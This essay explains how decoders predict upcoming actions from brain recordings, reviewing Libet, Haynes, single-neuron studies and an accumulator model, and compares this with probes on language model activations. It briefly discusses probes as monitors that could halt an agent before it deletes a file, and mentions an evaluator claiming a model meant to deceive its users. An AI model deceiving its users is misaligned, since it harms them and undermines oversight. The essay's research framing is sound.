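# What decoding future actions from neural activity shows about intention, in brains and in AI systems

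## What would it mean to decode an intention?

Neural decoding is the practice of predicting something about a person or an animal from a recording of brain activity, such as which picture a person is looking at or whether she will press a button with her left or right hand. Predictions of actions became famous through a 1983 experiment by the physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues, who found that electrical activity in the brain began to build up before the time when people said they first wanted to move. Philosophers, neuroscientists and journalists have often cited this experiment and its successors as proof that nobody has free will. In *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023) consider this reading uncritical.

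Researchers now do much the same with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents. A language model is an artificial neural network, and a researcher with access to it can record every number it computes while producing an answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) describes simple decoders trained to predict whether a model would call a tool, meaning an outside program such as a search engine. The decoders were right more than 90% of the time before the model had written any of its reasoning. An agent can send an email or delete a file within seconds, and developers and safety evaluators might use such predictions to stop it in time. Whether a decoder that predicts an action has found an intention is a separate question for both brains and AI systems.

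### Training and testing a decoder

A decoder, usually called a "probe" in work on AI systems, is a statistical model that assigns a label to recorded activity. *Beyond the brain-computer interface* (Loriette, Amengual and Ben Hamed, 2022) gives the example of identifying which arm a person moves. The experimenter records from the motor cortex on both sides of the brain over many trials, then trains an algorithm on the recordings, each labeled with the arm that moved. To predict the movement instead, the experimenter uses only the activity recorded before it.

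Suppose that the recording of one trial consists of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ. The most common kind of decoder, a linear one, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The decoder outputs "left" if s is above zero and "right" if it is below zero. Training adjusts the weights and the constant b so that the outputs match the known answers as often as possible. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes the same process geometrically, with each trial as a point in n-dimensional space and training as a search for the flat boundary that best separates the two kinds of trial.

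A good match on the training trials proves very little, because a decoder with a thousand weights and only eighty trials to fit can usually get all eighty right even if the recordings are pure noise. So the experimenter holds some trials back and scores the decoder on those alone. A common method is to divide the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. The decoder's accuracy is the average over the five tests. Loriette and colleagues add that tuning the decoder's settings on the test data inflates the score, which is why many studies set aside a third portion for tuning.

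A decoder's accuracy should be compared with the chance level, the score it would get with no information about the case at hand. With two equally frequent options, chance is 50%, and with four it is 25%. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the best probe predicted a language model's next move, one of four, with 66% accuracy. For a run of moves, the chance level falls quickly, to about 6% for two in a row and under 2% for three, so a score that looks poor may still be far above chance. Conversely, a high score can be uninformative when one option is more common. If someone presses the right-hand button in 80% of trials, a decoder that always outputs "right" will score 80% without distinguishing one trial from another. One safeguard is to find the chance level by experiment. *Hierarchical coding of local and global positions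 in episodic memory* repeated its whole analysis 1,000 times with randomly shuffled labels to find the scores that luck alone would produce.

Many studies report AUC, short for "area under the curve", instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a decoder gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a decoder gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two trials in which a person pressed left, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two in which she pressed right. The left trial has the higher score in three of the four possible left-right pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. In an example from Google's *Classification*, a spam filter with an AUC of 1 always ranks a spam message above a legitimate one, while a filter with an AUC of 0.5 does so only half the time, which is no better than chance. AUC does not depend on the threshold chosen for calling a case positive.

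Fields differ in how accurate a decoder needs to be. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, a paper on software for analysing brain scans, points out that neuroscientists mostly want to show that some information is present in the signal, so accuracies close to chance are common and acceptable. Such accuracies would be of little use to an engineer building a product.

### What there is to record

Every method of recording brain activity involves a trade-off. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to track rapid changes in electrical activity, but the signal is noisy and shows only roughly where in the brain it comes from. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain in fine spatial detail, but those changes lag behind the neurons' activity by seconds. A single image of the whole brain takes 1.5 to 2 seconds, and *Nowhere and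 Everywhere* (Schurger and Uithol, 2015) notes that a pattern of activity that contributes to an action may last less time than the blink of an eye. Electrodes inside the brain can record individual neurons clearly enough to decode a single trial, but they reach only a few sites. Because they require surgery, researchers can use them in people only where there is a medical need.

A language model is easier to record from. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A random draw then picks one token according to these probabilities. If it picks "all", that word is added to the text and the model computes new probabilities,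 in which "the" now has 0.77. Models generate whole essays this way, as well as the commands that agents use to operate other software. Many current models produce written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer or action.

The random draw limits how accurately the next word can be predicted. Just before the draw, the model's internal state determines the exact probability of each word, but not which word will be drawn. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, even a perfect decoder that always named the most likely word would be right only 44% of the time. Researchers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, as *Where's the Plan?* (2026) does.

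The network's activations are the numbers it computes along the way. Each token position has a long list of them, and each layer adds its output to the values from the layer below. A final step turns the last layer's result into probabilities. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position, so a prompt of a hundred tokens yields about 13 million activations. Information flows only forwards through the text, so the last token of the prompt is the only position with access to the whole prompt. The activations at that position make up the pre-generation state. Before the model has produced any output, they are the natural place to look for signs of what it will do.

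A model's activations can be recorded completely and without measurement noise, which no brain recording comes close to. An experimenter can also rerun the same prompt with a few activations changed to see what difference they make. But it is hard to know where to look, because there are so many places. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) observe in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* that researchers often choose a probe's layer and position by rule of thumb or by searching all the candidates, which takes a lot of compute. Among hundreds of candidates, a few will score well by luck. Probes also need to be compared with a suitable baseline, because some tokens are so common that a probe can often predict them without any help from the activations. *Where's the Plan?* trained linear probes on 1,000 texts to predict tokens further ahead, tested them on 200 others, and compared them with a baseline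 that used only the frequency of each token.

### Urges, wishes, forecasts and intentions

To intend an action is to be settled on doing it. Triggiani and colleagues, who include the philosopher Alfred Mele, describe a Dr. M who wanted to go to two parties held at the same time, one in San Diego and one in San Francisco. He lived midway between the cities, and his wishes left open where he would go. Then he decided on San Diego and began to make travel plans. On Mele's account, an intention is an attitude towards a plan, and its basic function is to get that plan carried out. A wish is less directly connected to action, because its function is to help bring about an intention.

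The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes intending from wanting by whether consistency is required. A person can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that she has time for only one, but it would be irrational for her to intend both. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) explains that people settle on plans in advance to coordinate what they do over time and with one another, and plans that cannot all be carried out are useless for that.

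Urges also differ from intentions. A concertgoer with a tickle in her throat may have a strong urge to cough but firmly intend not to. A forecast is not an intention either, even when it is about one's own conduct. Someone who always oversleeps after a night flight may be quite certain that he will oversleep tomorrow without intending to, and may set alarms to prevent it. The distinction between forecasts and intentions matters for decoding because a decoder produces only forecasts.

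Intentions also differ in how soon the person means to act. Bratman contrasts intending to start the car now with intending to start it later today. Mele, in *Free Will and Science*, calls the two kinds proximal and distal. A person can have a distal intention before taking any step towards the action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a person intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. The laboratory studies of movement are mostly about proximal intentions. When the recording begins, a volunteer who has agreed to press a button at some moment in the next minute already has a distal intention to press it, but she does not yet intend to press it now.

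Some psychologists define intentions as conscious. Mele disagrees, and gives the example of experienced drivers, who may signal before a turn without being aware of any intention to do so. If intentions need not be conscious, one can ask whether an AI system has them without first establishing that it is conscious.

### Information, use, commitment, intention

When researchers say they have decoded an upcoming action, they may be using the result to support any of four claims. The weakest is that the recorded activity carries information about the action. A stronger claim is that the system uses this information to produce the action, so changing the activity would change what the system does. A third claim is commitment, meaning that the action is settled and will follow unless something unusual intervenes. The fourth is that the system intends the action, meaning that it has settled on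 the action and this state guides its further reasoning and conduct toward carrying it out.

An example with an umbrella shows how these differ. Dark clouds over a woman's street predict that she will take her umbrella to work, but the clouds are not her intention and may play no part in what she does. Suppose she never looks out of the window and relies on the forecast on her phone. If the forecast had been for sunshine, she would have left the umbrella at home despite the clouds. So the clouds carry information that she does not use, while the forecast carries information that she does. But after reading that rain is 60% likely, she may be unsure whether to take the umbrella, and at that point she has not committed to anything. On another morning, the umbrella is at the bottom of the bag she always carries, where she forgot it last week. Barring accidents, it will go to work with her, although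 she does not intend to take it and may believe it is at home.

An intention also does not guarantee the action. She can decide to take the umbrella and then leave without it, just as Bratman can intend to start his car and not start it. So evidence that a system intends to do something is not yet evidence that it will do it.

People often assume, without noticing, that the brain uses whatever information a decoder can extract from it. Ritchie and colleagues describe a "decoder's dictum" that if a decoder can extract information from neural activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They argue that the dictum is false, and one of their examples comes from V5, a visual area that specialises in motion. In one fMRI study of motion perception, a decoder reached 86% accuracy with recordings from the primary visual cortex but only 65% with recordings from V5, so using accuracy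 to identify the area specialised for motion would have picked the wrong one. A decoder can exploit any difference in the data, including differences the brain doesn't use.

Some work on language models builds a similar step into its terms. *Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as present whenever a decoder can extract information about upcoming text from the activations, though it acknowledges that a powerful enough probe could infer plans that are not there. *Therefore I am. I Think* refers to a model's "latent action intent", based on probes and an experiment in which altering the activations influenced whether the model called a tool. The experiment is evidence that the model uses the information the probes decode, but it does not show that anything in the model was settled, or that it guided further reasoning as Dr. M's decision did.

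How much of this a developer needs to establish depends on the purpose. An alarm that halts an agent before it deletes a file only needs activations that carry information about the deletion, as long as the correlation still holds in situations unlike those in the training data. A developer who wants to prevent the deletion by editing the activations must find something the model uses. Someone deciding how late an interruption can still work must know when the model becomes committed. An evaluator who reports that a model meant to deceive its users is making a claim about intention, and a high score on held-out data is not enough to support it.

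## What did Libet and Haynes find?

### Libet's clock

Benjamin Libet wanted to compare when the brain starts preparing a voluntary movement with when the person becomes aware of wanting to make it. He timed the preparation using the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage over the brain's motor areas, which Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had described in 1965. To time the awareness, he had to rely on what people told him.

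*Time of conscious intention to act in relation to onset of cerebral activity* (Libet and colleagues, 1983) describes an experiment on five people, each tested in at least six sessions. Each volunteer watched a spot of light circle a clock face on a screen once every 2.56 seconds. After letting the spot go round once, she made a quick movement of the fingers or wrist of her right hand whenever she felt like it. Triggiani and colleagues add that Libet asked some volunteers to let the urge appear on its own, without planning when to act.

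After each movement, the volunteer reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. Researchers call this reported time W. In other series she reported when she became aware of actually moving, or when she felt a weak pulse on the back of her hand. The experimenters knew exactly when they had delivered each pulse, so they could use the pulse reports to estimate how far off a person's clock readings could be.

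Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential. It is usually too small to see above the noise in a single trial, so Libet averaged the recordings from 40 movements, aligned to the moment of movement. When volunteers reported no planning, the readiness potential began to build about 550 milliseconds (ms) before the movement, and W came about 200 ms before it. The build-up therefore preceded the reported wish to move by about 350 ms on average, and never by less than about 150 ms. Libet believed his volunteers tended to report events as 50 ms earlier than they happened, so he put the true time of awareness at about 150 ms before the movement. In series where volunteers remembered planning some of the movements, the build-up started earlier, about 800 ms before W.

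Libet concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a spontaneous act before the person is aware of having decided to act. He thought the person still had time after W to consciously veto the movement, so he took the readiness potential to be the start of the action without making it inevitable. His averages could not settle either point, because they included only stretches of recording that ended in a movement and so did not show how often a similar build-up occurred without one.

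### Doubts about the reported time

Later experiments have generally also found that the build-up comes before W, but the timing of W varies between them. In the studies that Triggiani and colleagues review, its average ranges from 74 ms to about 355 ms before the movement. Reports also vary widely within a single experiment. Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer, who obtained the 355 ms average, found a standard deviation of about 280 ms.

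Some of this variation comes from the equipment, because some laboratories count back from the first muscle activity and others from the button press, which comes slightly later. But the clock readings are also unreliable. When Dominik and colleagues repeated the whole of Libet's experiment in 2018, W was 105 ms later than in the original. Their volunteers also timed the pulse on the hand 193 ms later than Libet's had, perhaps because they had not practised with it. A fixed correction of 50 ms will not make W accurate if the times people give for a pulse can differ by almost a fifth of a second between laboratories.

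The wording of the question matters too. A meta-analysis of almost 40 experiments found that the interval between W and the reported time of moving was 28 ms longer when the instructions used the word "urge" than when they used "intention". Libet's team had offered their volunteers several words for the experience, including "intention" and "decision", and most volunteers chose "wanting" or "urge". W may therefore be the time of an urge, which a person can have without intending to act on it.

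Events after the movement can also change the reports. In a 2009 experiment by William Banks and Eve Isham, people heard a beep shortly after pressing a button. When the beep came a few hundredths of a second later, people reported a later decision, although the beep could not have affected when they decided. They seem to have inferred when they decided partly from when they appeared to have acted. Some people may have no separate moment of decision to report. In *Probing for Intentions*, three of the 12 participants said they experienced the intention and the action as simultaneous.

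*Tuning into the brain* (2025) reanalyses five earlier experiments and argues that people may base their reports of intention partly on the readiness potential, and that in some experiments it may even trigger the report. Signals like it are among the last stages of brain activity before a movement, so they are useful to someone trying to notice an intention. If this is right, the build-up has to come before W, because people can't base a report on a signal that doesn't exist yet. The gap that Libet measured would then be the time it takes to notice the build-up, and would not show that the brain had decided first.

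A 1990 experiment fits this proposal but does not prove it. Keller and Heckhausen asked eight people to count backwards from 3,521 in threes and watched for small wrist or finger movements that the people did not notice making. Readiness potentials also preceded these movements, but they were smaller on average than those before conscious movements. This could be because people notice an intention only when the build-up is large enough, or because attending to one's own intentions increases the build-up.

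### Predicting left or right

A readiness potential before a wrist movement shows at most that some movement is coming. John-Dylan Haynes and his colleagues wanted to know whether brain activity also reveals which of two actions a person will choose. They hoped to find this information much more than Libet's few hundred milliseconds before the reported decision, so that errors in the reported time would not matter.

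In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues had people watch a stream of letters in an fMRI scanner, with a new letter every half second. When people felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger. They also remembered which letter was on the screen when they decided which button to press. Afterwards, they picked it out from a display of the last three letters, or chose a fourth option if they had decided earlier than that. On average, people pressed the button 21.6 seconds into a trial, and they placed almost 90% of their decisions in the last second before the press.

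The team gave 36 people a behavioural test and kept 14 who already pressed both buttons about equally often, allowing a split of up to about 65 to 35. They did not ask participants to balance their presses, because keeping count would have encouraged planning. After scanning, they dropped two of the 14, leaving 12 in the analysis. One had pressed the right button too often, and the other had often reported deciding more than a second and a half before pressing.

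Each person did ten five-minute runs. For each run, the researchers estimated one pattern of brain activity for the left presses and one for the right presses, at 13 points in time from 10 seconds before the decision to 16 seconds after it. For each small sphere of brain tissue, they trained a linear decoder on the patterns from nine of the runs and tested it on the two patterns from the tenth, repeating this until each run had served as the test once. This method, called a searchlight analysis, produces a map of where in the brain the choice can be decoded at each point in time.

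After the decision, the motor cortex carried information about the choice, as expected, with accuracies of up to 75%. Before the decision, the information was in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and in a region of the parietal cortex that stretched from the precuneus to the posterior cingulate cortex, near the midline towards the back. It appeared in the scans 7 seconds before the reported decision, with an accuracy of around 60%. Because blood flow lags behind the activity of neurons, Soon and colleagues put the underlying activity at up to 10 seconds before the decision. Overall activity in these regions did not rise beforehand. Only its spatial pattern carried the information, which may be why nobody had noticed it before.

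The study also tried to predict when people would press. Activity in the supplementary motor area (SMA), which helps to prepare movements, and the neighbouring pre-SMA was most useful for this, starting about 5 seconds before the decision. The early information about timing therefore came from different regions than the early information about the choice.

Soon and colleagues suggested that the frontopolar cortex might be where the brain first makes the decision, with the precuneus storing it until it becomes conscious. They based this partly on a second experiment, in which seven people chose a hand when a cue told them to, waited for 4 to 10 seconds, and then pressed. Activity in the frontopolar cortex contained information about the choice from the moment of selection, while activity in the precuneus did so only from the wait onwards, including during the press. But these people chose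 consciously, so the experiment doesn't show that frontopolar activity several seconds before a conscious choice is already a decision. That earlier activity could equally be a slight leaning towards one side.

Haynes's group found similar signals in two further studies. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* repeated the button task with a more powerful scanner and decoded the choice from the frontopolar cortex with up to 57% accuracy. The earliest decodable information came about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision. *Predicting free choices for abstract intentions* (2013) replaced the buttons with mental arithmetic. Seventeen people chose freely between adding and subtracting numbers, and activity in the medial prefrontal and parietal cortex carried information about the choice 4 seconds in advance. Because the choice was not between left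 and right hand movements, this result is harder to explain as early preparation of a movement. Chun Siong Soon's dissertation, *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions*, reports an accuracy of about 60% across all three studies.

### What 60% amounts to

A decoder with 60% accuracy on a balanced choice between two options gets four predictions in ten wrong, where a coin would get five wrong. Information theory gives another way to express this. Before any prediction, a balanced two-way choice has an uncertainty of 1 bit. If a decoder is right with probability p, and equally often right about both options, its output removes this much of that uncertainty:

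I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With p = 0.6, the two negative terms are −0.442 and −0.529, so I is about 0.03 bits. The prediction removes 3% of the uncertainty about which button the person will press. At 57% accuracy, as in the study with the more powerful scanner, it removes about half as much. At 90% accuracy, it would remove 0.53 bits, leaving almost half of the uncertainty.

Even this little information can be statistically convincing. Twelve people with 20 patterns each give 240 predictions for one place and time. If these were independent, random guessing would get 144 or more right (60%) only about once in a thousand attempts. The searchlight analysis covered many positions, so Soon and colleagues used a stricter threshold, and the two regions still passed it. This is enough to show that the regions carry information about the choice, but showing that the choice has already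 been made would take much higher accuracy.

The accuracy for a single button press would probably be lower than 60%, for two reasons. First, each pattern the decoder classified summarised all the left presses or all the right presses in a run. A run contained only about ten choices, but combining even five of them removes a good deal of noise. The study therefore did not predict individual presses as they approached, although popular accounts often give that impression. Second, the searchlight selected the regions because they scored well, and some of that score is likely to be luck that would not carry over to new data.

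Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that the importance of such experiments depends on how early and how accurately they predict a decision. Predicting a decision a minute ahead would be far more unsettling than predicting it a tenth of a second ahead, as would 99% accuracy compared with 51%. People are already somewhat predictable, and advertisers rely on this, so he would want to know whether a scanner predicts decisions better than a person without one, such as his grandmother, could.

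### Predicting a choice from the previous one

A year before Aaronson's essay appeared, Lages and Jaworska, two psychologists in Glasgow, had made a comparison of this kind in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?* (2012). When asked to choose freely between two buttons, most people switch sides too often for their presses to be random, so knowing the last press helps in guessing the next one. Lages and Jaworska repeated the button task with 20 students and no scanner. They trained the same type of decoder that Haynes's group had used, but its only input was the person's previous press.

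In the button task, the decoder was right 61.6% of the time for the 12 students who met the 2008 study's selection rule. For all 19 students with usable data, its accuracy was only 55.4%, which was not significantly above chance. In a second experiment, 12 people chose between adding and subtracting, and their previous choice predicted the next with 64.1% accuracy.

Lages and Jaworska suspected that the scans might have picked up traces of earlier presses. Soon and colleagues had taken precautions against this, such as using equal numbers of left and right trials. This stops a decoder from scoring well by always predicting the more common button, but the left and right trials may still differ in which presses came just before them. If brain activity from one press lasts into the next trial, a decoder can then use it to predict the next press. Lages and Jaworska recommended balancing the four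 combinations of previous and current press (left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right).

They did not claim to have refuted the study, and they pointed out a difficulty for their own explanation. Traces of the previous press should have been strongest at the start of the trial and then faded, but decoding accuracy in the scans rose in the seconds before the decision and fell soon after it.

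Aaronson also called for a direct contest between fMRI and machine learning algorithms given only the earlier presses. He had once written a program that predicted whether a user would next press G or H, based on which key had usually followed the same short sequence of presses. It regularly predicted about 70% of presses correctly.

In *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* (Allefeld, Soon and colleagues, 2013), Haynes's group found that 11 of the 12 people in their button study switched buttons more often than they repeated a choice, and that the previous choice predicted the next about as well as it had in Glasgow.

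| Choice and study | People | Accuracy from scans | Accuracy from previous choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, Soon and colleagues | 12 | about 60% | 64% |
| Add or subtract, *Predicting free choices for abstract intentions* | 17 | about 60% | 62% |
| Left or right, Lages and Jaworska, selected students | 12 | no scans | 61.6% |
| Left or right, Lages and Jaworska, all usable data | 19 | no scans | 55.4% |
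| Add or subtract, Lages and Jaworska | 11 | no scans | 64.1% |

Allefeld and colleagues also estimated how much uncertainty remained about each choice given the choices before it. About 0.94 bits remained for the buttons and 0.965 bits for the arithmetic, so knowing the earlier choices removed about 0.06 and 0.035 bits. A prediction with 60% accuracy removes about half as much uncertainty as the earlier choices did for the buttons, and only slightly less than they did for the arithmetic. They warned against directly comparing accuracies from scans with those from behaviour, because the scan accuracies are based on patterns combined over a run, while the behavioural ones concern single choices.

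Similar accuracies do not show that the scans were reading the previous press. Suppose that they were, and that the decoder identified that press with accuracy q. Suppose also that people switch sides 64% of the time. Anyone using the scans to predict the next press would then bet on a switch. The bet succeeds if the decoder was right and the person switched, or if the decoder was wrong and the person did not switch:

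accuracy = 0.64q + 0.36(1 − q)

For this to reach 60%, q would have to be about 0.86. Decoding a press made many seconds ago from the scans would have to be more accurate than decoding a current press from the motor cortex, which was only 75% accurate. Combining trials over a run changes the exact number, but the previous press should still be much easier to decode than the next one.

*Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014) tested this by rerunning the original analysis with each pattern labelled by the previous choice. The decoder found no information about the previous choice in any of the regions, and in the seconds before the decision the original labels gave significantly higher accuracy. This is good evidence against a simple carry-over from one press to the next. The reply accepts that there must be some connection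 between neighbouring trials, since choices do not come out of nowhere. A slowly shifting preference, shaped by several earlier presses, could still produce an early signal of this size, and would carry information about the next choice without being a decision.

Another objection is to how these studies line up their recordings. Rusconi and Valleriani (2016), in *Predict or classify*, simulated random decisions between two equivalent options, using a model whose signal contained no information that could predict the choice. When they lined up the trials on the final event, standard decoders achieved above-chance accuracy long before that event. Lining up recordings this way relies on knowing when the decision will come, which a forecaster would not know. The simulation shows that above-chance accuracy need not mean the choice was predictable, but it does not show that the scanner results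 arose this way.

EEG results have been less striking than fMRI results. Jeay Bizot (2023) compared choices that participants were instructed to make, planned in advance, or left until the last possible moment. A build-up began a second or more before the spontaneous button presses, but a decoder could not predict the spontaneous choices until very close to the movement, so a visible build-up does not necessarily reveal which choice is coming. This does not contradict the fMRI results, because scalp recordings could miss a fine pattern in the frontopolar cortex.

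### Recording single neurons

Electrodes inside the brain gave much higher accuracies. *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex Predicts Volition* (Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman, 2011) studied 12 people with severe epilepsy whose doctors had already implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The patients watched a clock like Libet's, pressed a key whenever they felt the urge, and then reported when the urge had begun. On average, they placed it 193 ms before the press, close to Libet's figure.

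The electrodes picked up 1,019 units, each a single neuron or a small group of neurons that the recording could not separate. Of the 760 units in the medial frontal lobe, which includes the supplementary motor area, 128 (17%) fired at a different rate in the last 400 ms before W than they had one to two seconds earlier. Some fired faster and others more slowly. The number of units whose rate had changed grew as W approached, from 55 a full second before it. In the temporal lobe, only 8% of units changed their rate before W, about as many as chance would produce.

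Fried and colleagues then trained a decoder to distinguish the activity shortly before W from this earlier baseline. With 37 units recorded together in one session, it was right 73% of the time half a second before W. With 256 units from the supplementary motor area and pre-SMA, it was right more than 80% of the time half a second before W, and 70% of the time almost a second before. To reach 256 units, the researchers had to pool units from different patients and treat them as if they came from one brain, so they never predicted any one patient's decision from 256 units at once.

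An accuracy of 80% removes about 0.28 bits of uncertainty from a balanced two-way question, nearly ten times as much as 60% does. But Fried's decoder distinguished activity just before a reported urge from activity a second or two earlier, whereas Haynes's distinguished left from right. All the activity Fried's decoder classified came from trials that ended in a key press. Only three patients could choose which hand to use, and in this small sample the units predicted the hand well above chance.

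The team also used the decoder to estimate the time of W. It detected W in 98% of trials, on average 152 ms too early, with a standard deviation of 370 ms. That is impressive for a signal from a few hundred neurons, but the typical error is longer than the interval between the urge and the press.

These recordings also help to judge how reliable W is. When Fried and colleagues shifted all the reported times by up to 200 ms, about as many units still appeared to change before W. When they shifted the times by several hundred milliseconds, the count no longer matched. This suggests that the reports were not wildly wrong, provided the change in the neurons reflects the urge. It may instead reflect the movement. W and the key press were so close together that the researchers could hardly separate them, and the time at which the neurons changed correlated as well with the press (0.49) as with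 W (0.48).

### What the researchers and their critics conclude

Soon and colleagues also claimed that unconscious brain activity had influenced the decision for up to 10 seconds before it became conscious. They proposed what they called a tentative causal model, in which information flows from the frontopolar cortex to the precuneus and later to the supplementary motor area. *Decoding and predicting intentions*, a 2011 review by Haynes, similarly suggests a causal chain that begins outside awareness. But neither the button study nor the arithmetic study changed the early activity to see whether the choice would change too. The order in which regions become decodable is compatible with either a causal chain or a common cause that affects one region earlier than another.

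Fried and colleagues were more cautious about causation, saying it remains unclear whether the changes they recorded cause the experience of deciding. They proposed that the feeling of will arises when the combined activity of neurons in the medial frontal lobe crosses a threshold, and a simple model based on their recordings behaved this way.

The philosopher Alfred Mele does not deny that brain activity precedes conscious decisions, but he rejects the conclusion that the brain has already decided by then. Lam (2016), in *The Volitional (In)significance of Neuroscience*, sets out the objections from Mele's work and the philosophical debate around it. First, people may become aware of a decision slightly after making it, so a late report does not show that the decision itself was unconscious. Second, the early activity may be necessary for a decision but not sufficient. Third, flexing a wrist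 for no reason may have little in common with the choices people care about when they discuss free will, which involve reasons and consequences.

The second objection is especially damaging to the strong reading of the fMRI results. If early activity only made a left press somewhat more likely, the decoder would do better than chance even though the person was still undecided. Lam mentions the reply that 60% may reflect the limits of today's scanners and decoders, and that a better instrument might detect a settled choice in the same activity. That is possible, but 60% accuracy could result from either a weak leaning measured well or a settled choice measured poorly.

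Marcel Brass, who co-wrote the 2008 study, has since argued against the usual reading of such experiments. In *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will* (2019), he, Ariel Furstenberg and Mele argue that the activity before a conscious decision reflects the process of deciding, not its outcome. They also point out that when participants accept the instructions, they form a conditional intention to press a button when the urge comes. On this view, that conscious intention helps cause each press, because it sets up the process that later produces the urge and turns it into a movement.

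## How can activity build up before a movement when nothing has been decided?

To obtain the readiness potential, Libet averaged only stretches of recording that ended in a movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that this selection could explain most of the build-up. In their account, activity in the motor areas constantly drifts up and down, and a movement starts when the activity happens to drift high enough. Averaging the recordings that lead up to these movements would then produce a smooth climb, even though no movement had been decided on when the climb began.

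### A leaky accumulator

The model comes from research on perception. A driver who sees a dark shape in fog may need a moment to tell whether it is a car, and psychologists have long modelled such decisions as the adding up of noisy evidence until the total crosses a threshold. Libet's volunteers had no evidence to add up, because they were supposed to move at an arbitrary moment. Schurger and his colleagues therefore kept the mechanism but gave it only a constant push and random noise. Over a short time dt, the level of activity x changes by

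dx = (I − kx) dt + c dW

The constant push, I, represents the volunteer's general sense that she ought to move before too long. The term kx is a leak that reduces the activity faster the higher it gets. The random kick dW is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance dt, and c sets its strength. Every trial starts at x = 0, and a movement follows when x first reaches the threshold. The published values are I = 0.11, k = 0.5, c = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.298, with time in seconds and activity in arbitrary units.

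Without noise, x would rise until the leak balanced the push, at I − kx = 0. It would settle at I/k = 0.22, below the threshold, and the volunteer would never move. Noise scatters x around this level. The leak shrinks the variance v at a rate of 2kv and the noise adds to it at a rate of c², so v settles at c²/2k. The standard deviation is therefore c/√(2k), or 0.1 with the published values. The threshold is only 0.078 above the average level, so a fluctuation of less than one standard deviation is enough to reach it. Without the push, x would fluctuate around zero, three standard deviations below the threshold, and volunteers would wait far too long.

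Schurger and colleagues call the threshold crossing the "neural decision to move now" and treat it as the moment of commitment. They compare it to tipping the first in a row of dominoes, where the rest will fall unless someone quickly takes one away. They place the crossing about 150 ms before the button press. Their volunteers reported an urge to move 152 ms before the press on average, so people may be reporting the decision when it happens. The reported time of the urge (W) varies so much between laboratories that such a close match is partly luck.

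### Why the average climbs

A simple game with a fair coin shows the effect. A player's score starts at 0, goes up one for heads and down one for tails, and the game ends when it reaches 3. One toss before the end, the score must be 2. Two tosses before the end, it must be 1, because a score of 3 would already have ended the game. The last two tosses are therefore always heads. If someone aligns a thousand finished games on their final toss and averages the scores, the average will climb steadily over the last two tosses, even though the coin is fair. A player with a score of 1 has only a one in four chance of finishing two tosses later, but the average at two tosses before the end includes only the cases where that happened.

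The accumulator works the same way, except that its level changes smoothly. Because the leak is slow, x tends to be close to where it was a moment ago. Once x has settled around its average level, the correlation between its values is e^(−k), about 0.61, when they are one second apart and 0.14 when they are four seconds apart. Lining up the trials on the crossing selects moments when x was high. Just before those moments x was usually fairly high too, and further back it was, on average, closer to its average level. Each trial's other ups and downs come at different times, so they cancel out in the average, leaving only the shared approach to the threshold, which looks like a smooth curve.

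The size of this effect is easy to work out if one ignores the starting phase and lines up all the moments when x is at 0.298, whether or not it has been there before. Looking forwards from such a moment, the leak pulls x back towards 0.22, and the expected gap shrinks by a factor of e^(−kt) after t seconds. A settled process of this kind has the same statistics when run backwards, so the expected level t seconds earlier is

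0.22 + 0.078 e^(−0.5t)

| Seconds before reaching 0.298 | Average level | Share of all moments with a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.231 | 46% |
| 3 | 0.237 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.249 | 39% |
| 1 | 0.267 | 32% |
| 0 | 0.298 | 22% |

The last column is for a process that keeps running after it reaches the threshold. Two seconds before the event, the average has already begun to rise, but x is above that level 39% of the time anyway, so nobody watching x then could tell that a movement was coming in two seconds. The full model counts only the first crossing in each trial. Excluding paths that had already been over the threshold lowers the earlier averages and makes the final climb steeper.

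The same selection affects Fried's single-neuron recordings, which also came only from trials that ended in a key press. Schurger and colleagues point out that a decoder could also tell early from late activity in data from their model, where no decision is made until activity crosses the threshold. The model may also explain why slow brain signals have been poor triggers for brain–computer interfaces that must detect on their own when a user wants to move. If activity often approaches the threshold and falls back, such a device will keep raising false alarms.

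### Fitting the waiting times and the readiness potential

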